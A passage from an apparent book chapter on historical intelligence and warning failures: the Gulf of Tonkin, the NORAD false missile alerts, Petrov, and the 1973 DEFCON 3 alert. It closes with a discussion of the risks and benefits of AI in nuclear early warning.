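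An attack two days earlier, on August 2, had been real. The destroyer Maddox was collecting signals off the coast while South Vietnamese commandos raided nearby islands in a covert Pentagon program. Three torpedo boats chased the ship in daylight and left one bullet hole in it. Johnson did not retaliate. Intercepts had shown the boats receiving contradictory orders, which suggested that a local commander had acted rashly. Johnson sent the Maddox back with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and publicly warned Hanoi. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, asked to end it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, thought that leaving would look weak and overruled him.

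### Morning: an alert and a battle with radar contacts

The next alarm came at 7:15 a.m. Washington time, when it was already evening in the gulf. Marines at a listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warned of a possible operation against the patrol, and 25 minutes later they added that three boats had orders to prepare for "military operations" that night. The intercepted text did not name a target, and the Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations" could also mean a long journey. The Marines, with August 2 in mind, assumed that the patrol was the target. Herrick did not know this was an interpretation. By 8:40 he was telling his superiors that he had information of an imminent attack by torpedo boats, without the "possibly" that had qualified the Marines' report.

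Robert McNamara, still defense secretary, called Johnson at 9:12 to report unidentified vessels on the radar. The University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 4 August 1964* transcribes another call that morning, in which the two men discussed what to bomb if an attack came. Johnson wanted targets "already picked out" so that he could hit about three of them "damn quick". Sharp had asked that the commander at sea be free to destroy the boats' bases. McNamara advised against it because Washington would lose control of the size of the response, and Johnson agreed. At 9:55, before anyone had fired a shot, McNamara told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he would go further than hitting the boats and choose a separate target, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964).

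The contact that started the shooting appeared on the Maddox's radar at 10:34, closing at nearly 40 knots. About 6,200 yards away, it seemed to turn. Officers in the ship's combat center thought a boat had launched a torpedo and was turning away, although North Vietnamese crews were trained to launch from under 1,000 yards. The sonar operator had heard a spike of noise and had not called it a torpedo, but the officers concluded that it was one.

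Both destroyers opened fire and began to swerve. Their rudders reflected the noise of their own propellers, and the sonar crews mistook it for a new torpedo whenever a ship changed course. By 12:35 p.m. the crews had counted more than two dozen torpedoes and perhaps thirteen boats. Most of the radar contacts lasted a few sweeps and vanished. The Turner Joy fired over 300 rounds at them, while the Maddox's main gun director thought he was aiming at high waves. Navy pilots dropped flares where the radar showed contacts and could see the destroyers' wakes clearly, but they saw no boats.

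### Afternoon: doubt, approval and one translation

The Pentagon recorded its calls that day, and the LBJ Library's *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August* shows how quickly officers planned a strike before the evidence was settled. At 10:59 a.m. Sharp was already proposing targets to General David Burchinal of the Joint Staff. By 1:24 p.m. the Joint Chiefs had agreed on a plan to hit torpedo boat bases and oil depots.

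Herrick's doubts reached Washington at 1:59, when Sharp read them to Burchinal over the phone. Herrick reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" and that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them. No one aboard the Maddox had seen anything. Herrick also suggested a thorough air search in the morning. Sharp then largely discounted the warning because he also had reports of boats destroyed. Nine minutes later, Burchinal asked him whether he was sure there had been a torpedo attack. "No doubt about that, I think," Sharp answered.

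Nobody in Washington could speak to Herrick directly. In *Excerpt from Ellsberg's Memoir, Secrets*, Ellsberg recalls reading Herrick's cables in the Pentagon and notes that voice contact extended only as far as Sharp's headquarters in Hawaii. Sharp could not reach the ships by voice either, and he told his staff to stop sending top-priority messages because so many had clogged the circuit. He later complained that the carrier group's commander was interpreting the Turner Joy's reports instead of passing them on.

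Johnson had lunch with McNamara, Rusk, Bundy and CIA director John McCone from 1:36 to 2:55. He probably approved the strike there or soon afterward, because an officer was having the order typed at 3:34. But the order depended on confirmation. At 4:40 Sharp told Burchinal that a slight doubt remained and that they were "not to go until we are confident" that an attack had taken place. He suggested waiting an hour or so if necessary. Herrick's warning had never flatly denied an attack, and by then he had cabled that the first ambush was genuine and the rest confusing.

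At 3:33 the NSA had issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. According to it, two American planes had been shot down and "we had sacrificed two ships". Shortly before 5:00 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs reviewed the evidence and found five reasons to believe in the attack. Two were sightings of lights and gunfire, one was Sharp's own opinion, and two came from the translation. Sharp read the translation and told Burchinal at 5:23 that it "pins it down better than anything so far". Burchinal replied that McNamara was satisfied. At 6:07 Sharp agreed to go ahead, though he was still waiting for another report from the Turner Joy.

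### Why the intercepts seemed to settle it

The translated intercept appeared to be the enemy's own account, unaffected by the weather and nerves that had confused the crews. Intercepts had been right two days earlier, when an alert from the listening post at Phu Bai let the Maddox prepare for a torpedo boat attack.

This time it had combined two messages that a Navy listening station at San Miguel in the Philippines had intercepted minutes apart and reported separately. In San Miguel's version of the first, the North Vietnamese had sacrificed two "comrades". This fits the casualties of August 2, as do the claims about aircraft. The second message described planes falling into the sea, but observers on the coast had probably seen flares that night. Hanyok could not establish how "comrades" became "ships", because the Vietnamese original is missing from the agency's files.

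The timing was wrong too. A North Vietnamese operator had logged the first message for sending at 11:42 a.m. Washington time, about an hour after the first shots and in the middle of the supposed battle. Before that, someone had to write it, encode it by hand and probably relay it through another station, so its contents must date from about the time the destroyers opened fire or earlier. The NSA's translation left out these times, so officials who received it in mid-afternoon read it as a summary of a battle that had just ended.

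Some of the analysts had been unsure which day the message referred to. One linguist remembered that they settled on August 4 because the time of the intercept matched the time of the reported fighting, a choice that Hanyok likens to a coin toss. But officials wanted to use the message to determine whether there had been any fighting. The morning's intercept had led the crews to expect an attack, and their reports of a battle then led the analysts to read an ambiguous message as a battle report. McNamara and the Chiefs counted that message as separate confirmation of the attack.

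Better information existed but moved more slowly. At 10:40 a.m., just about when the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that two damaged torpedo boats, including one named in its original alert, were about to be towed. San Miguel had read the morning's "military operations" message as being about refueling, which is not urgent, so it gave its report a low priority. That report came out at 2:38 p.m., two hours after the shooting stopped. The Marines' more alarming interpretation had gone out at the highest priority. The intercepts also gave reason to doubt the second "attack." On August 2 the Americans had picked up orders and position reports passing between the boats and the shore, but this time they picked up no such messages.

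The NSA was even more selective in its later reporting. Its official chronology that October used six of the 59 intelligence products that bore on August 4, and all six seemed to show hostile intent. In an earlier summary, the agency said the intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" that the boats had fought. When it asked the listening team aboard the Maddox for proof on August 6, the team had none. This selection came too late to affect Johnson's order, but the chronology became the main source for what Congress later learned about the intercepts. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), by the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, finds the case against a second attack convincing but disputes that the agency kept the full picture from decision-makers.

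### Evening: waiting for the planes

At that evening's National Security Council meeting, McNamara presented the attacks as fact. He mentioned no doubt in the opening remarks recorded in the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Rusk called the attacks unprovoked. McCone disagreed, saying the North Vietnamese were reacting to the raids on their islands. His objection was serious, but it concerned Hanoi's motive and assumed the attack had happened.

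Johnson wanted to announce the strike on television while Americans were still awake, but not before the planes were in the air. The launch was due at 8:00 p.m. At 8:39 McNamara called Sharp to ask what had happened and said he was holding the president back. Half an hour later Sharp told him that the first carrier would not launch until 10:00. "Oh, my God," McNamara said. He read Sharp a possible statement, and Sharp advised against it because it would alert the targets. Meanwhile the White House was committing itself abroad. The State Department's *U.S. Reaction To Events in the Gulf of Tonkin, August 1–10* lists messages from Johnson to the British and South Vietnamese prime ministers at 9:41 and 9:47.

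By 10:46 Johnson wanted to go on the air at 11:15. The second carrier was hours behind schedule and the weather over the northern target was bad. McNamara asked whether the carrier's aircraft could hit the southern targets instead, since the country could not "sit here" and do nothing. The first planes had left at 10:43, but McNamara did not learn this until 11:20. Johnson spoke shortly before midnight, more than an hour before those planes were due over their targets.

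McNamara's recorded calls with Sharp between 8:39 and 11:20 were about takeoff times, targets and the wording of the speech. None returned to whether the attack had happened. Officials had accepted the translation by 5:23 for reasons other than the broadcast, but the broadcast made a second look much less likely, because with each hour they would have had to explain a cancellation to more people. Johnson and his advisers had days to decide on a reprisal and used a few hours. Nothing in the gulf required a strike that night, since the destroyers were safe and the bases would still have been there after the daylight search that Herrick wanted.

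In a very similar incident six weeks later, on September 18, two other destroyers fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed as many as five boats sunk. Time's *Shots in the Dark* describes how the shells threw up spouts of water that produced new contacts on the screens. This time the Joint Chiefs had the area searched in the morning. The search found no wreckage or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. The search may not have been his only reason, since by then he had the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and, it seems, less faith in the navy's radar.

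### Honest error or a wanted pretext

Much of the record looks like honest error. The NSA's crisis team probably had fewer than ten people, who worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours and relied on linguists barely out of language school. Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, recalled that everybody wanted the intercepts quickly, without giving the analysts time. McNamara and Sharp asked for confirmation and held the order while they waited for it, which suggests that the facts mattered to them.

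On the other hand, Johnson and McNamara were choosing targets before anyone reported an attack. Officials had drafted a resolution on Southeast Asia in June and shelved it until a better moment. Johnson was also running for election against Barry Goldwater, who would have criticized any hesitation. These facts show that Johnson had reasons to strike, but they are weaker evidence that he wanted any excuse. Planning a response is normal two days after a real attack, and he had declined to retaliate for that one. He did not begin sustained bombing until after communist forces struck an American base at Pleiku in February 1965.

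A third version blames McNamara. Truthout's *The Real Tonkin Gulf Deception Wasn't by Lyndon Johnson*, by Gareth Porter, argues that he kept Herrick's and Sharp's doubts from the president, and cites a chronology prepared for the White House that left them out. That omission is suspicious, but it can't show what McNamara said over lunch. Johnson knew at least part of the problem, because he recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him the "comrades" might be two boats or two men.

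The evidence best fits a mixture of the first two readings. People made real mistakes, and leaders who were ready to strike accepted less proof than they would have needed to call the strike off. McNamara relied heavily on Sharp for confirmation, even though Sharp had been planning the reprisal since the morning. Officials with doubts mostly kept quiet. Cline said his people had orders to report the facts without commenting on how good the evidence was, because Johnson disliked uncertainty.

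### What a president could have known

The patrol's own messages gave enough information to estimate how often its torpedo reports were wrong. By that afternoon Herrick's officers had concluded that every torpedo report except possibly the first was noise from their own ships. When a crew has been wrong more than twenty times in two hours, its one remaining report deserves little trust unless independent evidence supports it. But Sharp and Burchinal set aside the false reports and treated what was left as reliable.

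Johnson could not have judged how reliable the reports were from their conclusion alone. The claim that North Vietnamese boats had attacked the U.S. Navy was well supported on August 2 and very weakly supported on August 4, but it was worded the same way both times. A president would face the same problem with a machine recommendation that gave no indication of how often the system was wrong in similar conditions. Even a stated error rate would need care, since one measured in calm seas would have been misleading in that night's weather.

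The case is only partly comparable to a crisis involving present software. The radar and sonar of 1964 recommended nothing, and people made nearly all the inferences from a flicker or a noise to an attack, so this is a poor example of automation bias. Two listening stations also read the same message differently, so someone could have noticed the disagreement, whereas commands that all used the same software might all make the same mistake. Software could, however, keep the original text, the time and a measure of confidence attached to each summary, which would have exposed the problem with the translation in minutes. Someone would still have to check that information, since the strike went ahead even though San Miguel's reports were already in the system on the afternoon of August 4.

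## False missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

A president warned of a nuclear attack has far less time to decide than Lyndon Johnson had in August 1964, when his advisers could have waited for a morning search. On November 9, 1979, and on three days in May and June 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, sent American command posts false reports of a massive Soviet missile attack. Nobody launched a weapon. Declassified records show how officers recognized the reports as false, and why ending the alerts took longer than doing so.

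### From launch to decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile as about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner. Infrared satellites would detect the exhaust of either kind shortly after launch. Coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars would detect land-based ones several minutes later.

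Four command posts compared this information: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center and a backup center in Maryland. Officers had three levels of telephone conference for assessing a warning:

- **Missile display conference:** duty officers compare what their screens show.
- **Threat assessment conference:** more senior people join, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and officers begin moving aircraft out of danger.
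- **Missile attack conference:** the president and all the senior officials join.

In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference by mid-1980. Officials well below the president therefore sorted almost all the warnings.

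*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019), written by a former NORAD commander, describes what must happen in the few minutes after the president joins the call. Officers must verify the president's identity, explain what the attacker seems to want, and describe the possible responses and their consequences, including civilian deaths and fallout in neighboring countries. The president may want advice from people who are hard to find, and must also consider whether the warning is false.

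The table below gives an unofficial, illustrative timeline in minutes. It assumes that a missile from a nearby submarine would take 12 minutes to arrive and allows six minutes for assessment, about as long as officials needed in November 1979.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | 30 | 12 |
| Detection and first report | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 6 | 6 |
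| Sending the order and launching | 3 | 3 |
| Left for briefing and deciding | 19 | 1 |

Officers could gain some time by calling the president before finishing their assessment. But an attacker could also use submarine missiles to destroy Washington and the command posts while the land-based missiles were still in flight, and the president would then have to decide before the submarine missiles landed.

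This is one reason published estimates differ. Another is that people start and stop counting at different points. William Odom, military assistant to Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined a threat assessment conference at 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979. A West Coast radar had indicated with high confidence that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom recalled wondering how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained until impact. The following June, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he referred to "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD" for a presidential response. Brzezinski reportedly believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

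All these figures assume that the president wants to respond before the missiles land. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, points out that a president can always hold back and gather more information. A president loses less by waiting when more of the American forces can survive an attack.

The October alarm also shows that reaching the president quickly is not enough. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing, so the Pentagon's duty officer did not call in Brzezinski or the defense secretary. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom could have connected the president instantly, but he thought nobody could have decided confidently on such uncertain data.

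### A test attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack, which NORAD had been using to test its computers, appeared on its live warning display and on screens at the other command posts. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the test data had moved into the live system for reasons nobody could explain. It calls the early press explanation, that someone had loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

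NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused the money. After the alarm, a separate test facility cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

An officer at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a detailed explanation from Harold Brown, the defense secretary, for Carter to read. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the display that the attack was false. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and detected nothing, and the satellites showed no launches.

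The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Their officers noticed in less than a minute that the two contradicted each other, and Brown reported that officials had conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to assess that no attack was under way.

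Accounts also disagree about whether the alarm put nuclear forces on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019), in *Arms Control Today*, also says both forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in defending the system, but his account is probably the better evidence because he gave it in a top-secret memo to the president less than two weeks after the event. Later writers may have confused the incident with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

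Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about reports that neither Carter nor his defense secretary had been told of the alarm at the time. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and found American officials complacent about false alerts. Senator Hart also asked why nobody had told Carter. NORAD officers replied that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start. That was a sensible reason not to wake a president, but it meant presidents depended on duty officers to judge correctly which warnings they needed to hear.

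### A faulty chip

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a chip worth less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that transmitted NORAD's conclusions, so NORAD's own screens showed no attack. Its staff had no display of what they were sending.

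A minor warning had come on May 28, when screens at two command posts showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, used declassified records to reconstruct what happened six days later. The records differ slightly on the times, which are all for the early morning of June 3:

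- **2:25:** The Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. By one account its officers call NORAD, which has detected nothing.
- **2:27:** The duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **2:28–2:29:** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch. The screen clears and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board.
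- **2:31:** The same screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:37–2:39:** The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles. The duty officer calls a missile display conference, and soon the screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed.
- **2:40:** NORAD judges the information false.
- **2:49:** The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference.
- **2:51:** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
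- **2:54–2:58:** NORAD gives a formal "no", the conference ends and the Strategic Air Command ends its alert.

Officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and each command post was receiving something different. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer raised the level of the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. Raising the level also set off the procedure that put the Pacific Command's aircraft in the air after NORAD had judged the warning false.

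According to the Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown with Carter's questions, the head of the Strategic Air Command ordered the bomber engines shut down, and a senior watch officer kept the president's airborne command post on the ground after it had taxied into position. The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the White House was informed but the alert ended before the news could reach Carter or Brown.

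On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. The Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines, although everyone already knew the equipment was unreliable. Officers ended the display conference within four minutes, but the bomber alert lasted about 17 minutes. GAO classifies the display conference as another threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, places it below that level, and Podvig also considers GAO mistaken.

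NORAD then changed the format of its line checks and added a screen that showed its outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to check NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but argued that the people in the system would prevent any irreversible action.

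Hart and Goldwater were also reassured by how people responded. They wrote that the country had not been close to nuclear war, and called the order to start the bombers' engines prudent because aircraft need time to escape an attack. Podvig is less reassured, because the officers kept responding to a screen of random numbers while their own sensor data showed no sign of an attack. Their attack checklist had no step for what to do when they did not trust the machine.

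Both judgments are reasonable. Starting an engine is far short of dropping a bomb, and the president had given no order. But it helped that the night was otherwise quiet. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the officers might have gone further if the false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. Such a test had set off its own alarm less than three months earlier, and that night the sensors would have shown real launches. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, once officers established that the missiles had come down on Soviet territory.

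### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms, and one of the least certain, comes from Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA. Gates wrote that Brzezinski told him Odom had called at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles on the way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and wanted to be sure that the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called again and said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

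The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 9, 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, matches the press reports about November. The hour and the large jump in the number of missiles fit June better. Odom was awake for the June alarm, since a later National Security Archive posting quotes him as saying he monitored the conference call and found it "eerie".

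Other details fit neither date well. Officers had already judged the data false by the time the June threat assessment conference began, so it is odd that Odom would relay a report of an all-out attack. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined several alarms, including the one in October 1979 that reached Odom at 4 a.m. The story is decent evidence that Brzezinski once feared an all-out attack, but it does not reliably show exactly how close he came to calling the president.

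### Moscow, 1983 and 1995

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning center, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov was in a similar position to the American duty officers, but relations between the two countries were worse and he had less independent data to check the warning against. The common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might have rejected the alarm without him.

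The alarm of January 25, 1995 did reach a head of state. Russian radar detected a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine missile, and officers activated the briefcase that lets the Russian president communicate with nuclear commanders. Boris Yeltsin consulted his defense minister and the chief of the general staff until it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. This time the rocket was real, but people misidentified it. Experts disagree about how seriously Yeltsin's advisers took the threat, and he had the advantage of facing a single rocket at a time of fairly good relations with the United States.

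### What a second detector adds

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 events a warning system examines is a real attack, and that its detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of other events.

Out of a million events, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms among the other 999,900 events. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

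99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Now add a second detector of the same quality whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first. It confirms about 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only one of the 1,000 false alarms. When both raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is

98 / (98 + 1) ≈ 99%.

The cost is that the two together miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent, if officers insist on both.

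The improvement depends on the two detectors' errors being independent. If one program feeds both reports, the second repeats the first's mistakes, and the chance that an alarm is real stays at about 9 percent. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second. About 100 false alarms then pass both checks along with the 98 real attacks, so about half of confirmed alarms are false.

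American designers combined satellites with radar so that each could check the other's warnings. On June 3, 1980, screens at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command appeared to show two separate warnings, but both came through the same equipment at NORAD, which had a faulty chip. The officers were lucky that the chip sent different missile counts to each place, because the mismatch gave them a reason to doubt the warnings.

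The calculation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody knows. If 1 in 100 events were an attack, as someone might fear at the height of a crisis, a single alarm from the same detector would be real about 91 percent of the time. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, but they would also find a false alarm much harder to dismiss.

### AI in early warning

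The main argument for using AI here is that it could give people more time to think. Satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. Better software might distinguish launches from these other sources more reliably and combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster. In the earlier illustrative budget, cutting assessment from six minutes to two would give a president facing a submarine attack five minutes instead of one. Chambers and colleagues recommend upgrading the warning that comes before any launch, and suggest better tools for presenting information to a president. According to Shanahan, the head of Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions while keeping the technology subordinate to people.

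The main argument against merging the data is that it could remove the checks that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Shanahan accepts that AI might improve early warning but worries that an error caused by a flawed model or enemy interference could spread through connected systems when people are under too much stress to question it. Podvig asks readers to imagine the officers of 1980 facing a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its conclusion.

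The November alarm is the more worrying precedent because the test scenario was realistic enough that NORAD's staff could not immediately reject it, whereas the faulty chip produced absurd numbers. An AI system that had learned what an attack should look like might make similarly convincing mistakes. Its developers would also have to train it largely on simulations and missile tests, since nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

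Separate programs could analyze the satellite and radar data while officers still had access to the original readings. That would keep some of the speed and most of the independence, unless the programs had learned the same errors from the same simulations. But speed was not the main problem in June 1980. About three minutes after the first false warning, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, yet the alert continued for another half hour because nobody ended it.

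Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the officers who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it, though they found little formal study of the question. An AI assessment shared by both groups would weaken that separation.

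## The October 1973 alert and officials who stepped in for a president

The officers who handled the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 doubted that an attack was under way, so they did not contact Jimmy Carter. On the night of October 24, 1973, senior officials left Richard Nixon asleep during what they considered the most serious confrontation with the Soviet Union since the Cuban missile crisis. They raised the readiness of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, and answered the Soviet leader in Nixon's name.

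### A letter and a meeting

Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, negotiated a ceasefire in Moscow that was due to start on October 22. Both sides largely ignored it, and Israeli troops closed in on Egypt's Third Army, a force of 20,000 beside the Suez Canal. Kissinger was partly responsible. He had told the Israelis that Washington would tolerate some "slippage" past the deadline, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the Pentagon's official history of the period.

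In his *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Leonid Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote that if Nixon refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, read the letter to Kissinger over the phone at 9:35 p.m.

Nixon was in poor shape to deal with it. Four days earlier he had forced the firing of the prosecutor investigating Watergate, the burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters and the White House cover-up that followed. Democrats in Congress were calling for his impeachment. Early that evening he told Kissinger on the phone that his enemies wanted to kill him and that "I may physically die". Kissinger had just heard from Dobrynin that Moscow would support sending Soviet and American troops, but he did not mention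 it.

After the letter arrived, Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president. Haig said no. When they spoke again at 10:20, Kissinger said he still had not talked to Nixon, who "would just start charging around" before they had analyzed the problem. Haig answered that Nixon had to be part of everything they did. But when Kissinger asked again about waking Nixon, Haig ignored the question and asked Kissinger to hold the meeting at the White House instead of the State Department. The Pentagon's historians point out that meeting there made it easier to claim the president's authority for whatever the group decided.

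The meeting began at about 10:40. Kissinger and Haig met with James Schlesinger, the defense secretary; Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs; William Colby, the CIA director; and two of Kissinger's aides. None of them held elected office. Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks earlier, and Congress had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford as his replacement.

Their evidence that the Soviets might intervene was indirect. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift of supplies had suddenly stopped, which Moorer thought might free the planes to carry troops. They drew the wrong inference from correct observations. The news agency JTA later reported that, according to declassified CIA papers, intelligence about a Soviet shipment of nuclear weapons to Egypt had caused the alert. The Pentagon's history does not include this intelligence among the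 signs Moorer gave the group, so its influence that night is uncertain.

At 11:41 p.m. Moorer, on Schlesinger's instructions, ordered American forces to DEFCON 3. DEFCON (defense condition) is a readiness scale on which 5 is normal and 1 means war. The Strategic Air Command prepared more bombers for quick takeoff, missile crews increased their readiness and commanders canceled leave. The group worried that Moscow might not notice in time, so it also moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division. At 5:40 a.m. the Soviet embassy received a reply in Nixon's name, warning that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences". Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, concludes that Nixon had seen neither Brezhnev's letter nor the reply.

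People at the meeting could object, and Moorer did at least once. When Kissinger suggested telling Israel to attack the Third Army if Soviet troops arrived, Moorer warned that this would give Moscow a justification for intervening. The bigger question was whether Brezhnev meant his threat. William Quandt, who worked on Kissinger's staff, thought the letter was a bluff. Kissinger himself called it one to a Chinese diplomat the next afternoon, though he said years later that he had not seen it that way and could not have taken the risk.

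The group feared that Soviet troops might arrive in the morning, but two hours still passed between Dobrynin's call and the alert, and Nixon was in the same building for the last hour. His advisers had time to wake him and decided not to, which makes this a clear case of advisers bypassing a president.

### Moscow's reading

The Soviet leadership noticed the alert almost immediately and met at 11:30 a.m. Moscow time, about an hour before the American reply reached the embassy in Washington. A Foreign Ministry official who attended described the discussion twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Brezhnev was indignant and could not see how anyone had found a threat in his letter. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to mobilize in response. The defense minister, Andrei Grechko, proposed calling up at least 50,000 men and occupying the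 Golan Heights, although he admitted that the army was not ready for immediate action. Most of the others refused to risk a war with the United States. Brezhnev then suggested not responding at all, saying that Nixon had become too nervous and that they should "cool him down".

Brezhnev had added the line about unilateral action to pressure Washington, and his government had no serious plan to send troops. The alert therefore probably prevented very little. By the official's account, its main result was to delay Brezhnev's speech to a peace congress by a day. The Nixon Foundation (2014) credits the American response with producing the final ceasefire. The UN Security Council did pass a new ceasefire resolution that day, but Washington had also urged Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to give up the idea of Soviet troops, and he did.

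Dobrynin was less inclined to blame nerves. On October 25, in his *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, he told Moscow that the White House was trying to distract people from Watergate and from Israel's conduct. The next day he complained to Haig about the secrecy. In *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*, Dobrynin noted that Kissinger and his deputy had phoned him almost hourly on the night of the alert to ask that Moscow wait for the president's reply, but neither they nor the reply mentioned the alert. The Americans were trying to send a signal through their forces without explaining it in any direct message, so Soviet leaders had to guess what it meant. They guessed that it came from an overwrought Nixon, which led them to stay calm, but a more frightened group could have taken the same guess as a reason to prepare for an attack.

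### Did Nixon approve the alert?

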